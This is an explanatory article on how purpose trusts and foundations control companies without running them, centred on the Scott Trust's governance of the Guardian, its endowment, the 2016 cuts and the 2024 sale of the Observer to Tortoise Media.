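# The Guardian's Scott Trust and other purpose trusts that control companies without managing them

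## How a trust can control a company without running it

A controlling trust is a trust, foundation or similar body that can choose most of a company's directors, or its most important officer, in order to protect a purpose. The purpose may be a newspaper's independence or the survival of the firm a founder built. The people in charge of the trust choose who runs the business but do not run it themselves. The Scott Trust has this power over the Guardian newspaper, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a version of it over the AI company Anthropic. The arrangement is old and common in parts of northern Europe. A foundation has controlled the Carlsberg brewery since 1882, and *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) found that foundations controlled a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations.

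### The three levels of a company

Company law divides power over a business among three groups. Shareholders elect the directors. The directors, acting as a board, choose the chief executive and oversee the results. The chief executive and other executives run the business day to day.

The law of Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, shows the pattern. Under § 141 of the Delaware Code, *Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Under § 211, *Meetings of stockholders*, shareholders elect that board at a yearly meeting. Shareholders also vote on a few large matters, such as a merger. But a shareholder who dislikes a product, a price or a new hire has no right to order a change, and can only vote for different directors.

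The trustees of a controlling trust usually hold shares in the company, and Delaware law entitles people to vote stock they hold on behalf of someone or something else. So there are normally two boards, the trust's and the company's, and the trust's board elects all or most of the company's directors. Those directors owe loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. They may decide against the trustees' wishes, but the trust has influence because they know its board will decide whether they get another term.

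Some trusts also choose an officer directly, as the Scott Trust does with the Guardian's editor. Delaware law also allows this, since a company's bylaws can set out how it chooses its officers.

### Trusts, foundations and the two halves of a share

In an ordinary trust, a person hands property to trustees, who become its legal owners but must manage it for the benefit of other people, the beneficiaries. Parents, for example, can set one up for their young children. If the trustees misuse the property, the beneficiaries can take them to court.

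The trustees of a purpose trust must serve a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries. Charitable trusts are the familiar kind. In most countries, courts will not enforce non-charitable purpose trusts, with a few exceptions, so some legislatures have passed statutes to allow them. Delaware's statute, which *House Bill No. 103* amended in August 2025, allows a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment" and lets a person called an enforcer hold the trustees to that purpose.

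Continental Europe mostly uses foundations to do the same thing. A foundation is a legal person and owns the shares itself, whereas in a trust the trustees own them. A foundation has a charter and a board but no owners. Copenhagen Business School lists an irrevocable gift from the founder and a purpose beyond the founder's own benefit among the defining features of such bodies. A foundation that controls a business company is called an industrial foundation. The United States had many of these until a 1969 tax law barred private foundations from holding more than 20% of the voting shares in a business.

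Whichever form the founder picks, the arrangement depends on separating two kinds of rights that a share normally carries. Control rights are votes, and economic rights are a claim on profits and on the proceeds if someone buys the company. *Steward Ownership*, a handbook from the Purpose Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for purpose-led ownership, describes this bundle as a choice that people mistake for something natural. In Delaware, one vote per share is only the default. Under the Delaware Code's § 151, *Classes and series of stock*, a company may issue classes of shares with full votes, limited votes or none. Alphabet, the parent of Google, uses such classes, which are usually meant to protect a founder's long-term plans from other investors. A controlling trust uses the same device to keep votes with people who must serve a purpose.

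### An example with invented numbers

Suppose Harbour Instruments has 100 shares, each with the same claim on profits and sale proceeds. Investors own 98 ordinary shares, and a trust owns the other two, which the charter calls Class A. If each share had one vote, the investors would outvote the trust 98 to 2, and the trust would elect no directors.

But the founder wrote into the charter that only Class A shares vote for directors, so the trust fills all five board seats at the annual meeting. The trust holds 2% of the capital, so when the company pays out $10 million in dividends, the trust receives $200,000 and the investors receive $9.8 million.

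The investors cannot undo this by sacking the board, because in Delaware only the class of shares entitled to elect a director can vote to remove that director without cause.

The founder could instead have given each Class A share 50 votes. The trust would have 100 votes against the investors' 98 and would win every seat, because the candidates with the most votes are elected. But if the company sold three more ordinary shares, the investors would have 101 votes and the trust would lose the entire board. An exclusive right to elect directors remains no matter how many shares the company sells, which is a large advantage for a business that must keep raising money.

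### The founder's problem

Hansmann and Thomsen think that the typical founder who gives up a valuable company in this way wants a kind of immortality, with the firm carrying on as a monument, often under the founder's name. The obvious alternative, leaving the company to the children, means trusting both them and "generations yet unborn", and research on family firms suggests that such trust is often misplaced.

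A sale has its own risks. According to Fortune (2026), many owners who spent decades building a company resist selling to private equity or to a larger firm that might restructure it and lay people off, and 27% of owners aged 55 and over are unsure about their succession plans. A buyer can make promises, but the people who made them will eventually leave. Ben Cohen, a co-founder of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, gives an example in an interview in the Purpose Foundation's book. When Unilever acquired the company, the deal gave an independent board legal authority over the social mission and put Unilever in charge of operations and finance. Cohen says this worked well for about 20 years. After the Unilever managers who had agreed to it left, their successors overruled the board, which sued. Cohen is a party to the dispute, but the weakness he describes is a general one, because the board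 depended on an owner it had not chosen and could not replace.

Besides heirs and buyers, the other difficulty is that votes belong to whoever owns the shares. However carefully a founder words the company's mission, that wording carries no votes at the annual meeting.

American law offers a partial remedy in the public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines this as a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Shareholders still elect the directors, and the duty to balance these interests is hard to enforce. Only shareholders can sue over it, not the members of the public whom the company means to help, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million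 worth if that is less. Even then, a director has met the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. If shareholders who care about the mission sell to others who do not, the new ones can elect a board that gives the mission little weight, and that board may well be acting lawfully. A trust addresses this by giving the vote to people who are legally required to pursue the purpose.

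### The bargain over incentives

A trust doesn't remove the risk that a company's purpose will be abandoned, because trustees can abandon it too. The usual safeguard is to make sure they would gain nothing by doing so.

Hansmann and Thomsen explain this with a theory first developed for nonprofit organisations. Someone choosing a nursing home for a parent cannot easily judge the care, and may prefer a home whose managers are forbidden to keep the surplus, because those managers gain little from skimping on care. A founder is in an even weaker position than that customer, because the trust will mostly operate after the founder's death. So the founder hands the company to people who cannot take its profits. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample of Danish foundations, directors received fixed pay averaging a little over $13,000 a year, about a third of what directors of listed companies earned, and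 one in ten received nothing. They were not given shares or options, so they would gain nothing personally from selling the company, even at twice the market price.

The drawback of this protection is that trustees who gain nothing by selling the company also have no financial reason to notice that its chief executive is failing. At Harbour Instruments, a blunder that destroys $100 million of value costs the investors $98 million, the trust $2 million and the trustees nothing. Many such boards also choose their own successors, so outsiders cannot vote them out and a hostile bidder cannot buy enough votes to replace them. Economists use the term "agency costs" for the losses that arise when people manage what they do not own, and in simple theory these should be heavy here. Hansmann and Thomsen treat it as a puzzle that Danish foundation-owned firms have nevertheless earned roughly average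 returns.

Investors have a related complaint that whoever controls the votes may not want what the shareholders want. Colin Mayer, a professor of management at Oxford, replies in the Purpose Foundation's book that this is largely the intention. He argues that the controlling owners should set the purpose and investors should profit from the company's success in pursuing it. This is a fair reply to investors who object to the purpose, but it does not address inattentive trustees, who can fail both the investors and the purpose.

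Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that pride, personal integrity, the good opinion of others and, above all, identification with the founder might keep directors attentive when money does not. The foundation directors they encountered often described their job as the one the founder had set out in the charter. Bonuses could arguably make things worse, because paying for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest, and a newspaper's profits are far easier to measure than its independence.

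Good motives cannot be assumed, though. After a 1988 Danish law, 17 savings associations became share companies controlled by new foundations. Only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and foundation directors were partly blamed for monitoring them poorly. Hansmann and Thomsen guess that the directors did so because the state had created the foundations, which left the boards with no admired founder to live up to. This is plausible, but their data exclude banks and so cannot test it.

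### Five working parts

Trusts with near-identical statements of purpose can have very different powers. To see what a particular trust can do, it helps to ask what right it holds, who picks the trustees, what they are told, what they may do when they disapprove, and who can overrule them.

The right to appoint may cover the whole board, a majority of it, a single seat or a named officer. Some bodies hold only a veto share, which lets them block listed decisions, such as a sale of the company, but not choose directors. A trust that elects the board of a Delaware company may need two annual meetings to replace a majority of the directors if they serve staggered three-year terms, because shareholders can then, by default, remove a director early only for cause.

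The founder of a Danish foundation normally picks the first board, which then elects its own successors. Some charters reserve seats for the founder's descendants or let an outside body appoint members. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, for example, appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation. Self-selection keeps would-be buyers out, but it also lets a complacent board choose the next one. The company may also influence who the trustees are. Anthropic chose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and later trustees must consult the company before choosing their successors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account of the original design by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers.

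Trustees have difficulty staying informed because they sit two levels above the people who know what is happening in the company. Company directors already depend on what executives report, and Delaware law protects them when they rely on those reports in good faith. Trustees who hear only from the directors get the information third-hand. They could join the company's board, but if the same people fill both boards, they end up monitoring themselves. Hansmann and Thomsen count the boards as separate when no more than two people sit on both, and allow that a small overlap may keep the foundation informed. A stock market listing gives trustees an assessment of the company that is independent of its executives, but the share price reflects investors' expectations of profits and may reveal little about how well the company serves the trust's purpose.

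The power to appoint directors gives trustees few options when they are unhappy with a company. They can talk to the directors, decline to re-elect them or, where the rules allow, remove them. They cannot order the company to withdraw a product. Dismissal is too drastic for most disagreements, and the directors know this, so trustees ordinarily rely heavily on talking to them.

Finally, somebody may be able to overrule the trustees. Without this check, neglect goes uncorrected, but anyone who can overrule them too easily has the real control. Denmark's regulator checks that foundations obey the law and their own charters. It can replace board members only for gross violations, not for poor profits or slack management, and private parties generally have no standing to sue over mismanagement. Philea (2026), an association of European foundations, describes a model law that makes the board itself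 responsible for much of the oversight. Board members have duties of care and loyalty, and there must be at least three of them so that they can monitor one another.

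## How the Scott Trust controls the Guardian

The Scott Trust owns every share in Guardian Media Group (GMG), the company that publishes the Guardian, so it doesn't need the special voting shares in the Harbour Instruments example. It can appoint and remove GMG's directors, and it chooses the newspaper's editor. It also owns an endowment of more than £1 billion, which lets it pay for journalism that loses money. Because the trust has so much power, much of its rulebook deals with when its own directors should refrain from using it.

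### From the Scott family to Scott Trust Limited

C. P. Scott edited the paper, then called the Manchester Guardian, for 57 years and bought it in 1907. He died at the start of 1932, and his son Edward, the new editor, died in a boating accident on Windermere less than four months later. *The Sons of C.P. Scott, and The Scott Trust* (Rylands Collections, 2017) recounts that the other son, John, who ran the business side, then bought Edward's shares and became the only holder of ordinary shares. If John had died owning a newspaper group worth more than £1 million, his heirs might have had to sell it to pay death duties, the tax that Britain then levied on estates.

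In June 1936 John Scott transferred the shares to seven trustees, including his son, his nephew and the editors of the group's two newspapers, and kept no financial interest himself. The deed obliged the trustees to carry on the company "as nearly as may be upon the same principles" as before. It is quoted in *Witness Statement of Dame Elizabeth Forgan OBE* (Forgan, 2011), which Liz Forgan, who chaired the trust from 2003 to 2016, gave to the Leveson Inquiry into the British press. The 1936 arrangement protected the Guardian from a forced sale and from any later owner with different politics.

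Gavin Simonds, a lawyer who advised Scott and later became Lord Chancellor, told him that he was trying to give up a property right, which was "very repugnant to the law of England". English courts, like most, generally refuse to enforce non-charitable purpose trusts. Forgan describes the original body as a discretionary trust, in which the trustees decide what, if anything, each beneficiary receives. So the Scott Trust was probably never a purpose trust in the strict sense, even while it was a trust.

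John Scott had kept the right to choose the trustees, and by 1948 his lawyers feared that his death would bring a tax bill after all. They drew up a new deed. As Brown (1995) explained in *Talk of the Trade*, a newspaper column on the media, Scott's right to choose trustees would now end when he died, and the trustees would fill vacancies themselves. Scott died in April 1949, and the tax authorities dropped their claim after three years of legal argument. The new deed also protected the paper from Scott's descendants, since no heir could fill the trust with allies. But it left the board answerable to nobody for its choice of members, making it what Brown called "a self-perpetuating elite".

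In 1992 the trustees restated their purpose as securing the Guardian's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity. The paper was to remain a quality national newspaper with no party affiliation, faithful to its liberal tradition and run as "a profit-seeking enterprise". The commercial wording made it harder to excuse bad management by pointing to good journalism, and Forgan has conceded that some people find it uncomfortable. When GMG bought the Observer, a Sunday paper, in 1993, the trust applied the same values to it but did not extend the promise of perpetuity, which mattered when the trust decided to sell the paper in 2024.

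The last change, in 2008, replaced the trust with a company. The trustees did this partly because a non-charitable trust has a limited lifespan in English law, while their duty was supposed to last for ever. They also saw a hypothetical risk that a future change in inheritance tax could threaten the paper's independence, according to Ponsford (2008), in *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years*. They moved their GMG shares into a new private company, Scott Trust Limited, became its directors and wound up the old trust. The new company's constitution forbids dividends and any change to the core purpose. If the company ever closes, its assets must go to a body with a similar purpose.

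Scott Trust Limited is a company, so it is a trust in name only. Its directors owe their duties to the company, whereas the old trustees held property on behalf of others. In November 2024, five of the directors held the shares equally and could neither sell them nor draw a dividend (Ponsford, 2024, *Scott Trust appoints new member as it nears crucial Observer sale decision*). Because the shareholders come from the board, the change from a trust to a company made little difference to who holds power.

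### Which board decides what

Under its Governance Framework (Scott Trust, 2024), the trust's core purpose is to secure "the financial position and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity". Its subsidiary purpose is to promote press freedom and liberal journalism in Britain and elsewhere, which it may do only where this is consistent with the core purpose. A charity, the Guardian Foundation, works on the subsidiary purpose.

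The trust relies on GMG's board to develop a business strategy and oversee the managers who carry it out. A third company, Scott Trust Endowment Limited, looks after the investments. The main decisions are divided as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | The Scott Trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, salary and removal of the editor-in-chief | Scott Trust | Decides |
| What the paper publishes | Editor-in-chief | None, though the editor must warn its chair of serious risks to the paper's reputation |
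| Chair of GMG | Scott Trust | Decides, after two GMG directors have joined its nominations committee for the purpose |
| Chief executive of GMG | GMG board | Its chair gives advice, as does the editor |
| Three-year plan and yearly budgets | Chief executive and editor draft them, and the GMG board approves them | Gives or refuses final approval |
| Ordinary acquisitions, borrowing and lawsuits | GMG board | None, unless a lawsuit threatens its purpose or the paper's independence |
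| Sale of all or a significant part of the Guardian, a merger, a major reorganisation, or a material change to the business model | The company concerned proposes it | Must consent in advance, by 75% of its directors |
| Investment of the endowment | Endowment company | Appoints that company's directors and approves its policies |

With 12 directors, the 75% rule means nine must agree, so any four can block a decision. The trust also has the final say on everything else, because the Framework makes it the "ultimate arbiter" of any conflict that the boards cannot resolve. As GMG's only shareholder, it could dismiss GMG's directors if they refused to accept its ruling.

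The Framework keeps the trust informed in several ways. The chairs of the trust and of GMG attend each other's board meetings without a vote. Any GMG director may tell the trust whatever he or she knows about the company. A single audit committee serves all three companies and reports to each board. The trust and GMG boards ideally meet together once a year, and GMG's chair gives the trust a yearly opinion on how well the GMG board is working.

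Much still depends on the trust's chair, who keeps the other directors informed about GMG between board meetings. The board meets only four to six times a year, plus an away day. A chair who sits in on every GMG meeting may get drawn into running the business. Under the Framework, both chairs are supposed to watch for that and stay out of some discussions.

### The editor

The trust protects independent journalism mainly by choosing the editor-in-chief, which it has done only twice since the start of 1995. Alan Rusbridger held the post for 20 years, and Katharine Viner succeeded him in 2015. Journalists have a say in the appointment, but the trust decides. Brown recalls that when Peter Preston was appointed in the 1970s, the trust used a form of electoral college and agonised for a week because the staff were almost evenly split between Preston and John Cole, who later became the BBC's political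 editor.

A new editor receives one instruction, to carry on the paper "on the same lines and in the same spirit as heretofore", as it is usually quoted. New World Encyclopedia's *Charles Prestwich Scott* traces those words to the will of the paper's previous owner, John Edward Taylor the younger, who died in 1905. The trust's 1936 deed has "principles" in place of "lines" and "spirit", and Forgan calls the deed's wording the sole instruction to an incoming editor.

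Neither version names a policy that the editor must support. Scott's essay for the paper's centenary, *A Hundred Years* (1921), comes closest to a fuller brief. Scott wrote that a newspaper's main job is to gather news and that opponents have as much right to a hearing as friends. He also wanted the editor and the business manager to work side by side, with the editor "just an inch or two in advance". Rusbridger took the instruction to mean reinterpreting the paper's values for the present day, and said it was not about "preserving the Guardian in aspic".

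Once appointed, the editor alone decides what the paper publishes. Forgan told the Leveson Inquiry that the trust's directors do not discuss the paper's editorial or political line. The trust has a committee that watches over the Guardian's reputation, but it has no role in editorial decisions.

At a House of Lords hearing recorded in the Select Committee on Communications' *Minutes of Evidence* (2008), Lord King of Bridgwater, a former cabinet minister, asked Paul Myners, then GMG's chairman, how an editor could be independent if the trust was determined to see C. P. Scott's liberal tradition followed. Myners replied that "liberal" meant such things as rigorous pursuit of the truth, compassion and tolerance of other views, and had nothing to do with party. The trust kept "a weather eye" on whether the paper lived up to this tradition, but he could remember no case in eight years where it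 might have thought an editor had departed from it. He pointed out that the Observer had broadly supported the invasion of Iraq and the Guardian had not, and that each editor had made up his own mind.

The trust's papers took opposing positions on the Iraq war, which is good evidence that the trust imposed no line. It also suggests that the word "liberal" rules out little, since it could cover both positions on such a divisive question. The trust's influence on what the Guardian prints must come almost entirely from whom it appoints.

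If an appointment goes wrong, the trust can dismiss the editor. Forgan called this its only disciplinary measure and thought its bluntness was a merit. A director who dislikes an article can only respond by sacking the editor, so directors are not tempted to meddle, and an editor who knows this can take on difficult stories. The drawback is that a mediocre editor is fairly safe. Forgan expected the trust to support its editor until he was in serious breach of the promise to carry on as before. The Framework sets a looser test, under which the trust may act if, for example, it is concerned that the editor is not achieving the trust's purpose. The trust also sets the editor's salary, which gives it a means of influence besides dismissal.

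The editor normally discusses her objectives with the trust's board once a year and gives an editorial update every quarter. The board notes the objectives but does not vote on them. On the editor's advice, the trust also appoints a readers' editor, who serves a three-year term and investigates complaints about the journalism. In Forgan's time, only the trust could dismiss the readers' editor. If the paper's editor falls out with GMG's managers, she can bypass GMG's board and appeal to the trust, although Forgan thought an appeal would probably mean the trust had already failed.

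The editor is a director of the trust and sits on the board that can dismiss her. The other directors meet without her at least once a year, and she loses her seat when she leaves the job. But she has some influence over who becomes chair, and therefore over who would lead any move to replace her. The trust must consult her before it selects a new chair, and her written approval counts towards the 75% that the appointment requires.

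### What the 2021 review changed

For decades, Guardian Media Group (GMG) owned other businesses whose profits supported the Guardian. By 2021 it had sold most of them, and readers' online payments had become its largest source of income. The Scott Trust reviewed its governance between April and November of that year. It concluded that the structure had been built for the old group, and that the trust's and GMG's boards both had important roles that needed clarifying. Four directors of the trust and two of GMG carried out the review and set the new division of roles.

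The trust kept the power to appoint the editor and GMG's chair and to approve large investments. It also remained responsible for the endowment and for guarding the organisation's values. GMG's board became responsible for all the organisation's functions, including choosing the chief executive. Two of the trust's directors with news experience, Emily Bell and Mary Ann Sieghart, moved to GMG's board to strengthen it.

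The review also settled where the editor stands in relation to the chief executive. The editor is solely responsible for journalism and the chief executive for commercial and financial strategy. Both sit on GMG's board and answer jointly to it for carrying out the strategic plan. Only the editor has a seat on the trust's board, however, and the chief executive attends by invitation. This formally gives the editor the slight precedence over the business side that C. P. Scott wanted. The business side lost rank, because chief executives had previously been full directors of the trust. The Scott Trust's *Corporate governance* statement for the year to April 2018 lists David Pemsel as one, and its statement for the year to March 2021 lists his successor, Annette Thomas, who left that summer.

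### Who the directors are

The articles of Scott Trust Limited allow between 8 and 18 directors, though the board normally has no more than 12. A nominations committee recommends candidates and the board appoints them. In 2011, according to Forgan, a new director needed the support of 75% of the existing directors. The Guardian says it advertises non-executive posts, but Ponsford found in 2024 that some staff still thought the trust was secretive about how and why it recruits people.

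Most directors serve five years and can serve five more. A director can stay longer only in exceptional circumstances and with the votes of 75% of the other directors. A member of the Scott family may serve for up to 20 years in all. The chair may serve for up to 15, counting time as an ordinary director, and must have substantial experience of journalism. Under the Framework, the chair should also have "bravery and integrity", because he or she may have to respond quickly when the editor is in trouble. A former editor can become chair only in extraordinary circumstances and with the unanimous approval of the board.

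Insiders dominated the trust when it looked for a new editor in 1995. Five of its ten trustees came from the group's newspapers and two more were Scotts. By November 2024 the 12 directors included only two Guardian employees, Viner and a legal affairs correspondent, and one Scott. The others included a historian, a barrister, a publisher and a former investment banker, and several had run news organisations or written for them. A board with fewer insiders is less likely to confuse the interests of the staff with those of the paper, but it also knows less at first hand about what happens there, so the reporting arrangements matter more.

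The correspondent Haroon Siddique held the seat that the Scott Trust reserves for a working Guardian journalist. Staff hold an indicative vote on the candidates, and the trust makes the appointment. The journalist serves for at most five years and must keep the board's business confidential, like any other director. The trust insists that this person does not represent the staff, because a director's duty is to the company. Colleagues therefore get a director who understands their views, but they cannot instruct that director or demand a report on what the board discussed.

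Ponsford put the pay at £14,000 a year for directors and £68,000 for the chair, Ole Jacob Sunde, in 2024. The directors' fee is about as modest as the fees Hansmann and Thomsen found in Danish foundations. As in those foundations, nobody on the board would make money from selling the company.

### What the endowment adds

In 2008 GMG's other businesses included several radio stations and a stake in the car-sales business Auto Trader. Myners described these businesses that year as "a store of value to support our noble calling". GMG later sold them and put the proceeds into an investment fund, the endowment. The fund was worth £1,276.9 million at the end of March 2024, according to Scott Trust Endowment's *Performance Report* (2024).

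GMG used to have a large role in managing this money. A committee of the trust made the investment decisions, but until June 2020 its chairman was Neil Berkett, who also chaired GMG, the company that spent the money. The 2021 review called for more separation, and the endowment company, which the trust owns directly, now holds the fund. That company's board consists of the trust's chair, two other directors of the trust, up to three outsiders and the chief investment officer. GMG can send two of its directors, but they have no vote.

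When GMG's board wants more money, it asks the trust. The endowment company advises on how granting the request would affect the fund in the long run, and the trust's board decides.

GMG's cash shortfall is small relative to the endowment. In the year to March 2025, GMG had revenue of £275.9 million, and its operating business spent £24.3 million more cash than it brought in, down from £36.5 million a year earlier, according to InPublishing's *The Guardian Media Group publishes 2024/25 statutory accounts*. If the endowment covered that whole shortfall, it would pay out about 1.9% of its 2024 value. Even if its investments earned nothing, it could do so every year for about 52 years. In a statement quoted in MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Reports Worldwide Revenue Hike*, Sunde conceded that the outflow was "still a substantial number" but described much of it as deliberate investment in journalism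 and technology.

A trust that could only appoint directors could not make that choice. If its company were losing money, it could appoint new directors, but they would have no more money than the old ones. They would have to cut costs, borrow, or bring in investors who might want votes in return. The Scott Trust can avoid all three for as long as the endowment lasts. It can also use its money to apply more pressure than a private warning without dismissing anyone, by approving only part of a plan, or by funding a project for three years and then reviewing it.

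The same power could threaten the editor, because a trust that never comments on an article could still punish a newsroom through its budget. In 2008 the trust had little opportunity to do this. Myners told the Lords that the chief executive of the newspaper company set the budget, GMG's board approved it, and everyone largely accepted the editor's own figure. Today the trust has the final say on budgets, and its directors question how they will affect the quality of the journalism and the Guardian's long-term survival. The editor has some protection, since she helps to write the budget and GMG's board must take particular account of her views on what the journalism needs.

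Myners worried about the opposite problem, an editor who becomes "a trust child" and keeps asking for more. A large fund makes that easier, and the two halves of the trust's purpose conflict here, because money spent on reporting this year cannot support the paper in 50 years' time. Forgan thought this was the key tension in the system, and that managing it depended heavily on trust between the two chairs and between the editor and the chief executive. When they cannot agree, the Scott Trust's board decides, and the editor has a vote on that board but the chief executive does not.

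## What the Scott Trust did when it was tested

The first serious threat to the Guardian after John Scott gave up his shares came in 1966, when his son Laurence, who chaired the company that owned the paper, pursued a merger with The Times. By the mid-1960s the Guardian was losing money and depended on the profits of its sister paper, the Manchester Evening News, which the company also owned. The Times had money troubles too. The Guardian's editor, Alastair Hetherington, opposed the merger, which would probably have ended the Guardian as a separate paper.

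The trustees owned the company's ordinary shares, so it could not merge without their consent. Their chairman was Laurence's cousin Richard Scott, who was also the Guardian's Washington correspondent. He sided with Hetherington, and the trustees refused the merger. Roy Thomson, a Canadian newspaper owner, bought The Times. The Guardian cut its costs and kept going with money from the Evening News.

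Thomson had far more to spend than the Guardian did, so the owners of The Times might have preferred him anyway. Still, in an ordinary family firm, a chairman who was also the founder's heir could probably have pushed the merger through. Fifteen years later Thomson's son sold The Times to Rupert Murdoch, and a merged paper could easily have been sold to him too.

### Auto Trader and the endowment

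The trustees could afford to refuse because another business covered the Guardian's losses. From the 1980s the group also had a stake in Auto Trader, a magazine of used-car advertisements that later moved online and became worth far more than any of the group's newspapers. In 2007 GMG sold just under half of Auto Trader to Apax, a private equity firm. The next year it joined Apax in buying Emap, a publisher of trade magazines, for about £1 billion. The financial crisis followed within months, and GMG later wrote off much of what it had put into Emap.

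In early 2014 GMG sold the rest of Auto Trader to Apax for a little over £600 million. The trust could have stopped the sale but did not. The proceeds raised GMG's cash and investments to about £840 million, most of which became the endowment.

The price looks low in hindsight, because Auto Trader's shares were worth about £2.35 billion when it joined the stock market about a year later. But the trust's duty was to keep one newspaper going for ever, and until the sale the paper's survival had depended heavily on the market for second-hand cars. If that market had collapsed, the Guardian might have closed, whereas a doubling in Auto Trader's value would only have made a secure paper richer. GMG's managers had also misjudged Emap, and might misjudge other businesses unrelated to the Guardian.

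A fund carries a risk that Auto Trader did not, because an owner can spend all of a fund, whereas a business pays out roughly what it earns each year. Within two years of the sale, the Guardian was spending the fund quickly.

### The choice of Katharine Viner

In December 2014 Alan Rusbridger announced that he would step down as editor. The staff branch of the National Union of Journalists (NUJ) held a ballot on the candidates willing to stand in it. Katharine Viner, who ran the Guardian's American edition, won 438 first-choice votes, about 53% of the total. Emily Bell, who later joined GMG's board, came second with 188.

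The vote guaranteed the winner a place on the final shortlist but did not bind the trust, which also considered people who had not stood in the ballot. The trust appointed Viner in March 2015.

Because the trust and the staff wanted the same person, the episode doesn't show how much weight the ballot carried. The ballot probably made any other choice harder. A new editor chosen over a colleague with majority support would have had to win over the newsroom, and the trust cannot make journalists follow an editor they don't respect. The ballot also gave the trust information it might otherwise have lacked, since only a few of its members worked at the paper.

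### Losses, job cuts and Rusbridger's withdrawal

Rusbridger had expanded the Guardian in the United States and Australia and kept its website free, hoping online advertising would eventually pay for the journalism. Most of the growth in that advertising went to Google and Facebook. By January 2016 GMG's cash and investments had fallen to about £735 million, down roughly £100 million in less than a year. At that rate the money would have run out in about seven years.

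Viner and David Pemsel, the new chief executive, announced that they would cut costs by a fifth over three years, and in March 2016 they said that 250 jobs would go. Fortune (2016) thought that the Guardian should probably have made cuts earlier, as other newspapers had, but that earlier cuts might not have reduced the losses much and could have prevented its American expansion. The American operation has since become the Guardian's main source of growth, which supports Fortune's point about the expansion.

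The trust could have refused much sooner to fund the losses, or replaced the GMG directors who approved the spending. It did neither until new managers arrived with a plan, which it supported. Its delay fits the worry about trustees who have no money of their own at stake. However, almost nobody in the industry knew in 2013 which digital investments would pay off.

The trust had meanwhile chosen Rusbridger as its next chair. He was due to take over from Liz Forgan in September 2016. He would then have led the board that approves the Guardian's plans and can dismiss its editor, while his successor as editor was undoing part of his strategy. Any review of what had gone wrong would have been a review of his own decisions. Viner and Pemsel made it known that they wanted somebody else. In May 2016 Rusbridger withdrew, telling staff that he understood their reasoning, and Alex Graham, a television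 producer, became chair.

The trust's board had made the mistake, and the people it was meant to supervise corrected it. This was probably the right outcome, but it set an awkward precedent, since managers may also get rid of a chair who would ask hard questions. The trust's current rules make it very difficult for a former editor to become chair, but the sitting editor still has a say in who gets the post.

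The cuts worked for a while. In the year to March 2019 the newspaper business made an operating profit of £800,000, compared with a loss of £57 million three years earlier. The Guardian had cut about 450 jobs, some 120 of them editorial, and shrunk the printed paper to tabloid size. Much of the new income came from online readers, whom it asked to contribute without putting up a paywall. Then the pandemic reduced advertising and newspaper sales, and in July 2020 the Guardian announced 180 more job cuts. The endowment had let managers spread the first round of cuts over three years, but it did not prevent redundancies in either round.

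### The sale of the Observer

In September 2024 GMG announced that it was in talks to sell the Observer, the world's oldest Sunday newspaper, to Tortoise Media. ABC News' *Guardian Media Group in talks to sell the Observer newspaper to Tortoise* described the buyer as a "slow news" company. James Harding, a former editor of The Times, and Matthew Barzun, a former American ambassador to Britain, had started Tortoise five years earlier.

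GMG's chief executive, Anna Bateson, told staff that the trust had not offered the Observer for sale and that Tortoise had made the approach, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). She said managers were already thinking about the paper's future because it sold only in Britain, only on Sundays and only in print. The company expected it to start losing money within a few years. The same month, Ole Jacob Sunde, who chairs the trust, published a letter to staff through the Scott Trust (2024). He wrote that the trust was "not there to fill gaps in annual operating budgets" and that the group had to be honest about which areas would not be part of its growth. This description fitted the Observer, though he did not name it.

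The plan to sell the Observer to Tortoise Media promised £25 million of new investment in the paper and a commitment to keep printing it on Sundays, according to The Independent's *Sale of Observer newspaper to Tortoise Media agreed*. The trust supplied £5 million of this. Tortoise paid in cash and shares, and the trust's stake in Tortoise totalled 9%, according to the Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). The trust also received a seat on Tortoise's commercial and editorial boards. Tortoise promised to protect the Observer's editorial independence and to write the trust's liberal values and journalistic standards into its editorial code.

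The trust's 9% stake and seat on each board let it argue with Tortoise but not overrule it. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported that Harding was Tortoise's largest shareholder before the deal, with 32.5%. He became the Observer's editor-in-chief. The paper therefore passed from an owner whose main job is to choose an editor to a company in which the editor was a leading owner, as C. P. Scott had once been at the Guardian.

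Journalists at both papers voted overwhelmingly to strike, for the first time in more than 50 years. They walked out for 48 hours in each of two consecutive weeks in December 2024. The boards of the trust and GMG approved the sale on the Friday after the first walkout, before the second began. The companies signed the contract later that month and completed the sale on 22 April 2025.

The strikers won some protection. Anyone who didn't want to move to Tortoise could take voluntary redundancy, and Press Gazette understood that payments went up to £120,000 plus notice. The existing union agreement, which ruled out compulsory redundancies, would transfer with those who moved, but it could not protect them if the new business failed.

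**Other potential buyers.** The Media Leader, which covers the media business, understood that there were no other substantial bids. Two parties had made approaches through lawyers but given little detail, and Dale Vince, the founder of the energy company Ecotricity, was interested only if the talks with Tortoise collapsed. The lack of rival bids is weak evidence that Tortoise was the best owner available, because the trust had never auctioned the paper and a rival had only about 11 weeks between the announcement of the talks and the boards' approval. Sunde said he had wanted an ally with enough money, a long-term outlook and respect for the paper's independence and liberal values, and believed he had found one.

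Many journalists called the sale of the Observer a betrayal. The trust had applied the Guardian's values to the Observer since 1993, and staff had taken this to mean that it would look after the paper as well. The trust had well over £1 billion and the Observer was not yet losing money, while the buyer was a small company that was losing money. A Guardian article archived by News Sniffer, *Tortoise Media reduces losses after cutting spending and staff*, reports that strikers feared the deal would cost jobs and weaken the Observer's editorial independence.

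The trust replied that its core purpose names the Guardian and not the Observer. In its annual report, it said the two papers faced different challenges and needed different solutions. It argued that the sale would bring investment to the Observer and give it a digital presence, which it had long lacked.

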